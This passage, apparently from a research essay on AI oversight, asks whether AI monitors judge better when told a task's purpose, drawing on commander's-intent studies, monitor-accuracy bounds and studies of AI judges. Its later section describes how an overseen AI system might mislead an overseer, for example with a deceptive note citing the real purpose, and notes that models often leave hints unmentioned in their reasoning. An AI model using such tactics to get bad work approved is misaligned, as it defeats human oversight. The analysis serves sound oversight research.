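| They didn't refer to the statement of intent | The overseer checks the two criteria and forgets the purpose |
| They lacked tactical knowledge: one ordered a move that he had no time to finish | The overseer doesn't know that doctors cannot open export files |
| They wouldn't act until they knew more | The overseer holds up every piece to ask questions |
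| They had information about the enemy but didn't use it | The overseer reads that deletion follows export immediately, and draws no conclusion |
| They stuck to their assigned mission when events nearby endangered the whole operation | The overseer sees the danger but approves the script because it passes both tests |
| They and their superior defined a term such as "delay" differently | The overseer counts a record in an export file as "available" |

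The company commanders had served under their superiors for one week to 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer did better. With 16 people, he could have detected only a strong effect.

Briefing their plans back to the battalion commander didn't prevent these misunderstandings either. Such a briefing mostly tests whether a subordinate understands the plan, but the intent matters most once the plan stops working. A principal who wants to know whether an overseer understands the purpose should therefore ask about specific surprises. Shattuck proposed training that does this, in which the battalion's second-in-command writes three to five situation reports, films the commander and each subordinate separately as they reason aloud about the reports, then brings the group together to compare their answers and their reasons.

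### No group went without the purpose

Shattuck measured how well officers understood and applied a statement of intent, but couldn't test whether having one helped them, because every company commander in the study had one. If other commanders with only their detailed orders had matched their superior's intent 10% of the time, the statement would look very useful, but if they had matched it 34% of the time, it would look useless. The successful officers' habit of consulting the intent doesn't show that the statement helped, because careful people may both reread their orders and make better decisions.

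Still, the study suggests that a written purpose may not be enough. Professional officers had a week to study their orders, yet they missed their commander's intent in about half the cases, even by his own lenient count.

Some statements of intent may have been hard to use. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck described a brigade commander who was proud of his clear statements but had filled a long one with instructions for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked what his mission was, the brigade commander told him to take care of one thing, because otherwise another task force couldn't get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably clearer than the statement the brigade commander had worked hard on.

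### Values or preferred actions

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, compared two kinds of statement in a simulated law enforcement task. Some statements prescribed the commander's preferred actions, while others gave the values that subordinates should use to rank actions. The researchers measured how closely the subordinates' ranking of possible actions agreed with the commander's, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders, and −1 for reversed orders. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced more agreement.

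An overseer at the hospital might receive an instruction, such as "if the export is late, postpone the deletion," or a statement of values, such as "access to records matters more than finishing on time, and finishing on time matters more than cost." If the export finishes on time but the new system is late, the instruction doesn't apply, but the overseer can use the values to decide what to do.

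This study comes closer than Shattuck's to comparing a purpose with detailed criteria, and its results favour the purpose. But every participant received some kind of intent. The study also measured agreement with the commander, and subordinates can agree perfectly with a commander who is wrong.

Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, went further and expressed the values as numbers. Two Finnish air force commanders wrote their intent for two simulated air defence operations. They also gave weights to three aims: keeping their own aircraft, destroying the enemy's and saving missiles. For one operation, a commander gave these aims weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A computer model then scored each of 2,041 possible plans *p* as

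*V*(*p*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + *w*<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub>(*p*)

where each *w* is the weight of an aim and each *v* is how well the plan serves it. Some staff officers planned from the written intent alone, while others also had the weights and the model.

The researchers ran the plans in a combat simulator and showed the commanders what happened, without telling them how the officers had made each plan. The commanders rated from 1 to 5 how well each operation followed their intent. The operations planned from words alone scored 2, 2, 2 and 3. Those planned from both words and weights scored 4, 4, 5 and 5.

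Virtanen and colleagues acknowledge that this test was exploratory, with only eight plans and two commanders. Different officers made the two sets of plans, and those given the weights also had a model to rank the options for them, so they may not have understood the intent any better. The commanders could also see the results of the simulated battles, in which the plans made with the weights lost one aircraft in total and the others lost eight. A commander may well feel in hindsight that a victory with few losses is what he intended.

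The commanders' weights varied with the method used to choose them. Across the five methods they tried, the weight that one commander put on keeping his aircraft in a single operation ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. The order of the three aims never changed, however. A hospital would probably do better to give its overseers a clear order of priorities than to argue about exact weights.

### Confidence, discussion and unfamiliar situations

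People can misunderstand an intent without feeling unsure about it. In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) studied two headquarters staffs, mostly Singaporean soldiers, who ran the same kind of simulated peace enforcement mission under different commanders. At the start, middle and end, participants judged whether eight statements about the situation and the commander's intent were true, and rated their confidence in each answer. One false statement was that getting media credit for recapturing a naval facility would fit the commander's intent.

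The researchers scored how well each person could tell true statements from false ones:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* and *F* are the shares of true and false statements, respectively, that the person accepted, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing scores 0. One staff, which relied on email, text chat and meetings, averaged 1.35. The other, which also had video calls, shared maps and shared document editing, averaged 0.49. For someone with no leaning towards "true" or "false", these scores correspond to about 75% and 60% correct answers. Yet the two staffs' confidence did not differ significantly.

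The extra tools may not have caused the poor result. About two-thirds of the better staff had taken part in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with fewer than one in five of those who answered on the other staff. The better staff's commander had also given one officer the sole job of making sure that everybody understood his intent. Whatever the reason, people who understood much less felt about as sure of themselves as those who understood more. A principal will therefore learn little from overseers saying confidently that they understand the purpose.

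Talking through examples may help more. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, worked with 166 soldiers in 49 small teams. They distinguish *explicit intent*, the words in the commander's statement, from *implicit intent*, the expectations behind those words. Each team's leader described an imaginary situation and asked a series of "what if" questions. Team members said what they would do and why, and the leader used their answers to explain their own intent. After 45 to 75 minutes, the members' answers to a questionnaire matched the leader's more closely than before, and 70% said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice.

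*Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) reports a controlled experiment with 79 three-person teams of students in a simple tank simulation. The researchers varied the leader's briefing, the team's training in working together, and whether the situation was routine or new. Both the briefings and the training affected the students' *mental models*, their internal pictures of how the task and the team work. These mental models predicted performance more strongly in new situations than in routine ones.

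Advocates of informed overseers would expect this result, since criteria are least complete for work that nobody has done before. But better teams may simply form better mental models, and a leader's briefing can contain much more than a purpose. The experiment supports briefing people who will face surprises, but it doesn't show which part of the briefing they need.

### Open teams and hierarchies

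Several military experiments have used an online game called ELICIT to vary how much of the work each person can see. In the game, 17 players try to work out who is planning a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The game divides 68 clues among the players so that nobody can solve the problem alone (Nissen and Leweling, 2010, *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*). In an open team, everyone can work on all four questions. In a hierarchy, a leader oversees four groups that each work on one question, which closely resembles task decomposition.

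Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, ran the game with 136 graduate students who had all served in the military. Each hierarchy group could see only the clues posted about its own question. The researchers told half the teams that their colleagues were able and shared information freely, and warned the other half to beware of "moles and free-riders". When players trusted each other, open teams were faster and more accurate than hierarchies. When players were warned, open teams were slower than hierarchies and no more accurate. Hierarchies were about equally accurate with or without the warning.

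These results are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The analysis treats 136 players as separate data points, but they played in eight teams, and one player who shares clues well can help the other 16 on the team. Each combination of structure and trust had only two teams. Powley and Nissen's later journal article, *If You Can't Trust, Stick to Hierarchy*, reports that hierarchies performed well below flexible organisations, which makes the title's advice look rather too simple.

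A recent change in a team's structure can also distort a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) found that performance fell when teams moved from an open structure to a hierarchy, but later recovered. Someone who tested the hierarchy immediately after the move would have underestimated its performance.

Every player in the game knew that the team was trying to identify a terrorist attack, so the game is not evidence for keeping overseers blind to the purpose when they have reason to be suspicious. People in the "when" group, for example, lacked only the other groups' clues. Open teams and hierarchies differed in how much of the record their members could see, which is the fourth rung on the ladder of what an overseer can know. The purpose is the third rung, and everyone was told it. Like the hierarchies, a hospital could keep its overseers' work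 separate and still tell all of them why it is moving the records.

### Soldiers act, overseers judge

Shattuck's company commanders learned from a report that their situation had changed. The overseer of the deletion script gets no such report, and the script passes both its tests, so the overseer has to notice that something is wrong before knowing the purpose can help. If officers neglected their commander's intent even after learning of an unexpected change, overseers seem likely to neglect the purpose more often when the work looks normal. The hospital could add a question to the review form: "Could this stop emergency staff from opening a record, even though it meets its criteria?"

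Shattuck's percentages don't carry over to overseers. A company commander has many options, so he will rarely match his superior's choice by luck, but an overseer often has only two. If the principal would approve 90% of the pieces, an overseer who approves everything will agree with the principal 90% of the time without understanding anything. To find out what overseers have understood, the principal needs cases like Shattuck's, in which following the instructions and serving the purpose lead to different answers. It should also ask overseers for their reasons, or it will mistake lucky verdicts for understanding.

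Waiting for more information, one of the officers' failings, matters less in an overseer, who can usually hold back a piece of work and ask. The advantage of stating values should carry over fairly well, because Winner and colleagues asked people to rank possible actions, which is a kind of judging.

### An enemy inside the work

An army's enemy may use decoys, but it doesn't write the army's situation reports. Shattuck's reports were accurate, and the officers only had to interpret them. An overseer, however, learns about the situation from the work and any explanation that comes with it, and the overseen system may have written both. Suppose the deletion script contains a comment that the new system is already live. An overseer who understands the purpose perfectly may still approve the script, because the comment removes the reason for concern.

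So the successful officers' method of establishing the facts before consulting the intent works for overseers only if they can check the facts independently. It also matters who answers the overseers' questions. The leaders in Orvis and colleagues' study explained their own intent. If the AI system that wrote the script explained the hospital's purpose, it could teach the overseer to interpret that purpose in a way that makes its own work look fine.

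The ELICIT teams that received a warning come closest to this problem. But Powley and Nissen created the mistrust through instructions and planted no moles, so they measured how suspicion affects honest people. A real mole might have done more damage in an open team, where false clues could reach everybody, or in a hierarchy, where fewer people would see each clue and could challenge it. The experiment gives a principal some reason to limit what suspicious overseers receive from one another, but no reason to withhold its own statement of purpose from them.

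### Shared training

In Shattuck's study, company commanders often missed their superiors' intent even though they shared doctrine and training with them. An AI overseer has much less in common with its principal, so the principal should at least define words like "available".

AI overseers may make some of the officers' mistakes less often. A model that has read a lot about hospital computing may know that doctors can't open export files, and it can reread its whole brief before every verdict. This is only a plausible guess, and experiments with soldiers can't confirm it.

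AI overseers are also much easier to rehearse with. Shattuck's exercise took over two weeks and yielded eight decisions per battalion. A principal could give an AI overseer 200 imaginary cases in an afternoon, before it saw any real work, and compare its answers with the principal's own. The slow part would be writing the principal's answers, which would require some hard choices about what the principal wants. For human overseers, an hour of "what if" questions looks like a reasonable substitute, since long acquaintance seemed to make little difference in Shattuck's battalions.

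### Identical copies

Shattuck's officers went wrong in different ways, which can help a commander spot errors. Suppose each of a battalion's four company commanders misses the intent with probability 66%, as the strict count suggests, and that they err independently. All four would then miss it about 19% of the time. In the other 81% of cases, at least one gets it right, and the battalion commander can ask about any differences between their answers.

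If four copies of one AI model always read the statement the same way, all four miss the intent 66% of the time, and their agreement looks reassuring. Real teams fall between this extreme and fully independent mistakes. The officers all read the same order, so their mistakes were probably related. Copies of a model can give different answers when they check different pieces or when chance affects their output.

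People who work closely together can also come to think too much alike. In an experiment with 16-person networks, Lazer and his co-authors found that members of tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Copies of one model may start with the same theory before they communicate at all. A principal who wants an independent second opinion on what the purpose requires should ask a different model or a person.

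Copies do have one advantage over officers. A battalion commander has to correct each subordinate's misunderstanding separately, but a principal who finds a misunderstanding in one copy can reword the statement and correct it in all of them. This makes it worth testing one copy thoroughly. The principal still has to think of the test cases, though, and any misunderstanding they don't reveal will be present in every overseer.

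## Whether overseers judge better when they know the purpose

If faulty and sound work look exactly alike to an overseer, the overseer can only guess which is which. Xu gives a formula for the best result any overseer could achieve and measures how far short of it AI monitors fall. No experiment here varied only whether overseers were told the purpose, so the evidence on its effect is mostly indirect.

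### The most any overseer can achieve

The formula is about *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad pieces that the overseer rejects and the share of good pieces that it approves. An overseer who approves everything scores 50%, and so does one who tosses a coin. Under ordinary accuracy, an overseer who approves everything would score well whenever most pieces are good.

The limit is

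balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV, or *total variation distance*, measures how much good and bad work differ in what the overseer sees. For any set of possible inputs, we can compare how often good work and bad work each produce an input in that set. TV is the largest difference across all such sets. It is 0 if good and bad work produce every input equally often, and 1 if no input could come from both. An overseer's accuracy can be at most 50% when TV is 0 and 75% when TV is 0.5.

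To prove this, we can treat every overseer as sorting the possible inputs into those it approves and those it rejects. Suppose good work falls among the approved inputs with probability *G* and bad work with probability *B*. The overseer's balanced accuracy is ½[*G* + (1 − *B*)], which equals ½ + ½(*G* − *B*), and *G* − *B* cannot exceed TV. An overseer reaches this limit by approving exactly those inputs that good work is more likely than bad work to produce.

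Whether a statement of purpose raises this limit depends on how varied the overseer's work is. Suppose an overseer checks deletion scripts for two customers, a hospital and a clinic that has closed. The hospital needs its old records until its new system is running, but the clinic must erase its records as soon as it has exported them. A script that deletes at once is therefore wrong for the hospital and right for the clinic, and a script that waits is the reverse. If the two customers send the same number of each script, an overseer who doesn't know the customer's purpose sees immediate deletion just as often in good work as in bad, so TV is 0. If the overseer is also told each customer's purpose, TV is 1 and a perfect score becomes possible.

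By contrast, an overseer who works only for the hospital receives the same statement of purpose with every script, so the statement doesn't make good and bad scripts look any more different, and TV stays the same. Their code already differs, since a good script waits for the new system and a bad one doesn't. The overseer can use the purpose only to learn which difference matters.

Xu splits an overseer's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts, which helps to show where a purpose could make a difference.

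| Source of the shortfall | In the hospital case | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad work look alike in the input | A script waits for a date, and only the migration plan says whether the new system will be live by then | Showing the overseer the plan |
| The overseer lacks the knowledge to tell them apart | The overseer doesn't know that doctors cannot open export files | Telling the overseer that fact |
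| The overseer has what it needs but doesn't use it | The overseer never thinks to ask when deletion starts | A criterion, or perhaps the purpose |

### Naming what to check

In each of Xu's experiments on data leaks, a user asks an AI assistant for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, and a monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the assistant has given them another customer's data. Nobody can detect the leak if the leaked address looks as plausible as the right one, but anybody should notice it if the assistant says that the delivery address is "O+", a blood type. By mixing these two kinds of leak, Xu could set TV to any value from 0 to 1.

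Nine AI models served as monitors, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind today's best. At a TV of 0, they scored about 50%, the highest score possible. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Xu then added a sentence to the instructions asking whether the stated value was the right kind of value for the field. The seven models tested both with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, the extra sentence made no real difference, as follows from the formula.

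So the models had the evidence all along but mostly failed to use it until someone told them what to look for. Xu also tested the reverse, giving monitors a rule without the evidence to apply it. In this experiment, every leaked value looked plausible. Some monitors could compare the exchange with a second run of the same request, in which only other customers' data had changed, and others could compare it with the user's true details. The rule specified how to compare the two answers.

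| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The exchange and the true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors that saw only the exchange had to imagine the second run before applying the rule, and this didn't help at all. Similarly, an overseer who can't find out when the new system goes live can only guess the date, even if they know that emergency staff need the records.

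*trajectory-judge* (2026) gives similar evidence about instructions. Its AI judges could see every step an AI agent took. When they were told to look for a failed step instead of judging the outcome, they detected 31 percentage points more of the faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged.

These results apply only indirectly to statements of purpose, because Xu's added sentence named the exact check to make and so was much more like a criterion. A purpose such as "Emergency staff can open any record throughout the move" describes a result, and the overseer still has to work out that the script should wait for something. I expect a purpose to help less than the right criterion but more than no guidance, though Xu's data can't confirm this.

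Another of Xu's experiments suggests that broad guidance leads to more false alarms. In this experiment, the assistant's reply included the detail the user had asked for and another mentioned in passing, and the leak could be in either. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks there but only 1.4% of those in the passing remark, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Monitors told to object to any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing remark, but they also blocked 75.7% of harmless exchanges. A criterion resembles the narrow instruction, while a purpose is probably somewhere between the two, since many things about a script might conceivably affect emergency staff.

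A principal who tells overseers only their own piece of the task can't count on them to ask for the purpose when it matters. Xu tested monitors on cases that nobody could have decided, and let them answer that they could not verify a case. They chose that answer only 12.6% of the time. Some approved nearly everything instead, and others blocked most of what they saw.

### Facts, requirements and the question

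In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used seven public datasets and varied what an AI judge saw while keeping the model and the scoring the same.

Showing judges the source document improved their accuracy much more than using a more expensive judge did. Three judges read 1,100 claims and decided whether a document supported each one. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was far less accurate without the document than the cheapest judge was with it.

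However, the document supplies facts without explaining why anyone wants the claims checked. At the hospital, the equivalent would be the migration plan with its dates. To separate the effects of different kinds of information, Kumar and colleagues gave one judge 166 AI answers to users' questions, along with every combination of three things: the user's question, the source passages, and a list of requirements defining what counts as a defect.

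- The source passages accounted for the whole gain in detection, raising the share of errors found by about 32 percentage points.
- The stated requirements cut false alarms the most, by 3.59 for each error-free answer. (A judge could raise several false alarms about one answer.)
- Showing the question improved neither measure.

This three-part breakdown is less secure than it looks. Kumar and colleagues worked it out after they had wrongly predicted the results of a larger comparison that also varied the type of judge. The false-alarm figure is also based on only 33 error-free answers.

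Still, the question is the closest thing to a purpose in this experiment, because it shows what the answer is for, and seeing it didn't help. In another dataset, judges who had no supporting facts did worse when they saw the question, scoring 64.5% compared with 79.0% when they saw only the answer. They wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Seeing the question seems to have led the judges to think of their own answers and mark anything different as wrong. The instructions also differed slightly in wording between the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

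An overseer that knows the purpose could make the same mistake. For example, an overseer asked to make sure that emergency staff can always open a record might decide that the old system should keep running for a month. It might then reject a script that deletes the old copies a day after the new system goes live because it has become attached to its own plan, even though both plans would keep the records available.

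Another result from Kumar and colleagues makes this worry more plausible. They asked a judge to find errors in summaries of news articles, and sometimes also gave it a good summary written by a human. With the human summary, the judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences as errors, up from 31% with the article alone. It apparently treated a sentence as wrong if the human summary didn't contain it. For questions with only one right answer, seeing that answer improved the judge's verdicts. So an overseer's idea of a good solution helps when there is only one, but can lead to wrong verdicts when there are many.

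### A purpose without the criteria

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on the judge's complaints. They used instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a format. An AI system wrote a response, a judge reported its faults, the system revised the response, and the program counted how many requirements the revision met.

In one version, the judge saw what the user wanted but none of the checkable requirements. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points after one revision, because the system fixed 28 failures but broke 66 requirements it had already met. It would have done 13.9 points better with only an instruction to revise and no report. Two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

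That judge was in roughly the position of an overseer who knows the purpose but not the criteria. The experiment is therefore a good reason for a principal not to send a paragraph of purpose in place of criteria, even when the criteria are tedious to write. It is not a reason to avoid sending both. Knowing the request may have helped slightly, since a judge who saw only the response did about 4 points more damage.

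Clearer goals didn't always improve the final work either. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge who could see the full instruction whether the response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good. This reduced the share of met requirements that the judge wrongly flagged from 55.3% to 40.5%, but the revised responses were no better.

On the other hand, in *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found that most AI judges that couldn't see the user's request missed almost every action outside the limits it set, while judges that could see it caught between 60% and 94% of them. A request that sets limits serves partly as a list of criteria, which is probably why it helped so much more than the bare questions did. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), AI judges decided whether requests and responses were safe. Extra context explaining the request consistently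 helped on one set of prompts and had no significant effect on another.

How much an overseer learns from the user's request depends on how specific the request is. If the hospital asks that no record become unavailable, even for a minute, the overseer can check the script against that requirement. If the hospital asks only to modernise its record-keeping, the overseer learns almost nothing about when deletion should start.

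### People who judge one piece at a time

Human reviewers also have difficulty when information is missing. Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument correctly if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a whole film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. Another expert then added quotations against the argument. Each participant estimated how likely their step was to hold, and the whole claim failed if any step looked weak.

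When participants saw just the claim, they guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims. With the full arguments, the most accurate method of combining their judgements classified 34 of 49 claims (69%) correctly. But Ought chose that method after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice lowered the accuracy to 59%. Participants often disagreed strongly about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how cautiously Ought combined their answers.

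Under one setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them people had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The evidence showed that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

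The fault in the hospital's deletion script is also an omission, since the script lacks a condition that makes it wait. Ought's participants knew exactly what their evidence had to support and still overlooked the gap. So an overseer who knows what the script is for could find nothing wrong with any line and approve it.

Other mistakes came from seeing too little of the review. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review mentioned that one was a college graduate. Telling participants the purpose would not have corrected that mistake, because they needed a fact from another part of the review. Ought also tried to exclude people who had already seen other steps of the same argument, so the experiment doesn't show how well participants would have judged if they had known the whole argument.

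*Radiology reporting* describes a more direct comparison, a 1997 study by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information, then read them again five months later with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Clinical information usually combines a purpose, such as ruling out a fracture, with facts about the patient, so the purpose alone may have contributed less than three points. The radiologists might also have improved a little without the information, since they all received it on their second reading.

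### Telling workers what their work is for

Knowing the purpose might also help by making people care more. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this with 2,471 workers from the United States and India on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. All of them had to click on the centre of each cell in a medical image. The researchers told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked them. They gave a second group no explanation and called the cells "objects of interest", and told a third group that their work would be discarded.

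| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Chandler and Kapelner found that workers who knew the purpose did more work. After allowing for differences between the groups, they estimated that knowing the purpose raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from about a 3-point loss to a 4-point gain. Telling people that their work was worthless reduced their accuracy by about 7 points.

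The job resembles overseeing in that the workers examined material and marked what they found. But the centre of a cell is in the same place whatever the picture is for, so knowing about the cancer research could make someone try harder, but wouldn't help them decide where to click. With the deletion script, by contrast, the purpose determines whether the script is acceptable at all. This trial is therefore good evidence about motivation but weak evidence about judgement. Its result also fits what happened at Los Alamos, where the soldiers' output rose after Feynman's lecture, although they may have found better methods as well.

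There is some evidence that workers do better work when they see how the pieces fit together. Kinnaird, Dabbish and Kiesler (2012), in *Workflow Transparency in a Microtask Marketplace*, showed workers on the same market a description or a diagram of the whole sequence of tasks that theirs belonged to. In a task about identifying businesses, this significantly increased both the workers' willingness to do extra work and the quality of their work. In a task about identifying charities, it made them only marginally more willing, and the effects were weaker among less experienced workers. A diagram of the sequence could have shown the hospital's overseer that deletion comes before the launch, which a statement of purpose may leave out.

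It may be worth telling human overseers the purpose just to keep them interested, but it's much less clear that AI overseers need such encouragement.

### When the extra catches are worth the false alarms

Suppose the hospital has 100 deletion scripts, one for each department, and 20 of them delete records too early. Every script meets the written criteria, so a blind overseer approves them all. An informed overseer stops 15 of the 20 bad scripts but also stops 8 of the 80 good ones. These numbers are invented, and a real overseer might do much better or worse.

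| | Blind overseer | Informed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad scripts stopped, out of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Good scripts stopped, out of 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 80 | 87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |

By Xu's formula, a score of 82.5% is possible only if TV is at least 0.65. The blind overseer could in principle have scored just as well, because it reads the same scripts and the statement of purpose is the same for all of them. But without knowing the purpose, it had no reason to look for the relevant evidence in the scripts.

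Let *M* be the harm done by a miss and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. The blind overseer's mistakes do 20*M* of harm, and the informed overseer's do 5*M* + 8*F*. Telling the overseer the purpose therefore reduces the total harm if 15*M* is more than 8*F*, which means a miss must do more than 8/15 as much harm as a false alarm. The hospital easily meets this condition, because a false alarm might waste an hour of a programmer's time, whereas a miss leaves doctors without a department's records for two days.

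The answer depends heavily on how common bad scripts are. If a share *p* of the scripts is bad, and knowing the purpose leads the overseer to stop an extra share *d* of the bad ones and an extra share *f* of the good ones, it pays when

*M* / *F* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* *d*)

With *d* at 75% and *f* at 10%, as in the example, the threshold rises quickly as faults become rarer:

| Share of scripts that are bad | A miss must cost more than |
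|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 false alarms |
| 2% | 6.5 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 133 false alarms |

Even the last figure may be acceptable when patients could be harmed, but it would be absurd for a formatting error in a monthly newsletter. This is a reason to tell overseers the purpose when the work is new or dangerous, and to rely on criteria when it is routine and mistakes are easy to fix.

A false alarm can lead to new faults as well as delay. In another of Kumar and colleagues' revision tests, where the judge saw only the response, the system broke 331 requirements that it had already met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of these. The system broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't flagged, while changing something else. If the hospital sends every objection straight back to the AI system that wrote the script, the system may introduce a real fault into a good script. It would be safer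 for someone to check each objection first.

The hospital can estimate *d* and *f* by giving overseers test scripts with known faults. It should tell some of them the purpose and give the others an irrelevant paragraph of about the same length. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the wrong source document, it found 76.1% of the errors instead of 60.7%, but only because it flagged more of everything. Its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. If the hospital counted only the faults its informed overseers caught, it could mistake a similar increase in flagging for better judgment.

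One hundred test scripts would give only a rough answer. If an overseer stopped 15 of 20 bad scripts, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. If it also raised false alarms on 8 of 80 good scripts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The threshold could then be anywhere from about a quarter of a false alarm to 1.4 false alarms. That's precise enough for the hospital, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but not for a task where the two are about equally bad.

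Once an overseer has noticed the fault, the hospital also no longer has to rely on the purpose to catch it. It could tell overseers the purpose for only the first 20 scripts, of which about four will be bad. If the overseers judge independently, which copies of one AI model may not do, and each has a 75% chance of noticing the fault in a bad script, the chance that at least one notices it is over 99%. Somebody can then write the missing criterion and give it to the overseers of the other 80 scripts. They would then have an exact check to make, which is what helped Xu's monitors most.

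## Whether knowing the purpose makes overseers easier to mislead

The hospital's 20 bad deletion scripts were honest mistakes. An overseen system that has learned to win approval might try to get bad work past the overseer, and a statement of purpose could help it do so.

Someone who passes the hospital's statement on to an overseer could weaken it to "No record may be lost", which the faulty script satisfies. Or the statement could arrive intact, and the system that wrote the script could cite the hospital's real purpose to defend a script that defeats it. For example, the system might explain in a note that deleting the old copies at once frees server space, so staff can open records faster.

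An overseer can also make a mistake when nobody is deceiving it. Suppose another subtask involves switching off the password check on patient records during the move. The overseer reads that emergency staff must be able to open any record, sees that they could do so faster without a password, and approves. The hospital never agreed to this, but the overseer has treated a statement of what the hospital wants as permission for anything that helps achieve it.

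Exact copies of the hospital's statement prevent the altered wording, but they don't help with the note or the password check, because both start from the hospital's genuine words.

### Hiding the whole question

If an overseer makes a mistake because of something it reads, one remedy is to tell it less about the whole task. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a version of this on an early Claude model with 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They wanted the model's reasoning to be *faithful*, meaning that the reasons it wrote down were the ones that produced its answer.

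The model answered questions in three ways. It reasoned step by step, split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context, or split the question and answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. In one test, the user said they thought a particular wrong answer was correct. In another, the researchers planted a mistake in the model's reasoning to see whether its final answer changed, as it should if the answer depends on the reasoning.

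| | Step by step | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Splitting the question without separating the contexts made the model more suggestible, so the protection seems to have come from the separation. The protection was only partial, probably because the steps that wrote the subquestions and combined the answers still included the user's suggestion. The separation also lowered accuracy by about four points. The methods did not clearly differ under a second kind of bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was "A". The study covered one model and four sets of questions.

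The suggestion in this experiment was false, whereas a principal's purpose is true and relevant. The result is therefore a better reason to hide other people's opinions from overseers than to hide the purpose, though separate contexts hide both.

The loss of accuracy has persisted in newer models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with answers built from isolated subquestions. For GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, isolation lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, by 0.4 to 7.8 points, though it mostly raised accuracy in smaller models. The direct answer was much more likely to be wrong when the two methods disagreed. A hospital could likewise treat disagreement between a blind and an informed overseer as a sign that somebody should check again.

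Another approach is to train a model to ignore suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tried four such methods on two small models. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. In most cases, the training worked much less well when the suggestion came after the answer options instead of before them. An overseer trained this way to resist excuses might also pay less attention to the hospital's purpose.

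A principal can't simply ask an overseer what swayed it either, because its written reasons may leave out the influence that mattered. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave hints to 12 reasoning models and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

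### Claude Code's approval check

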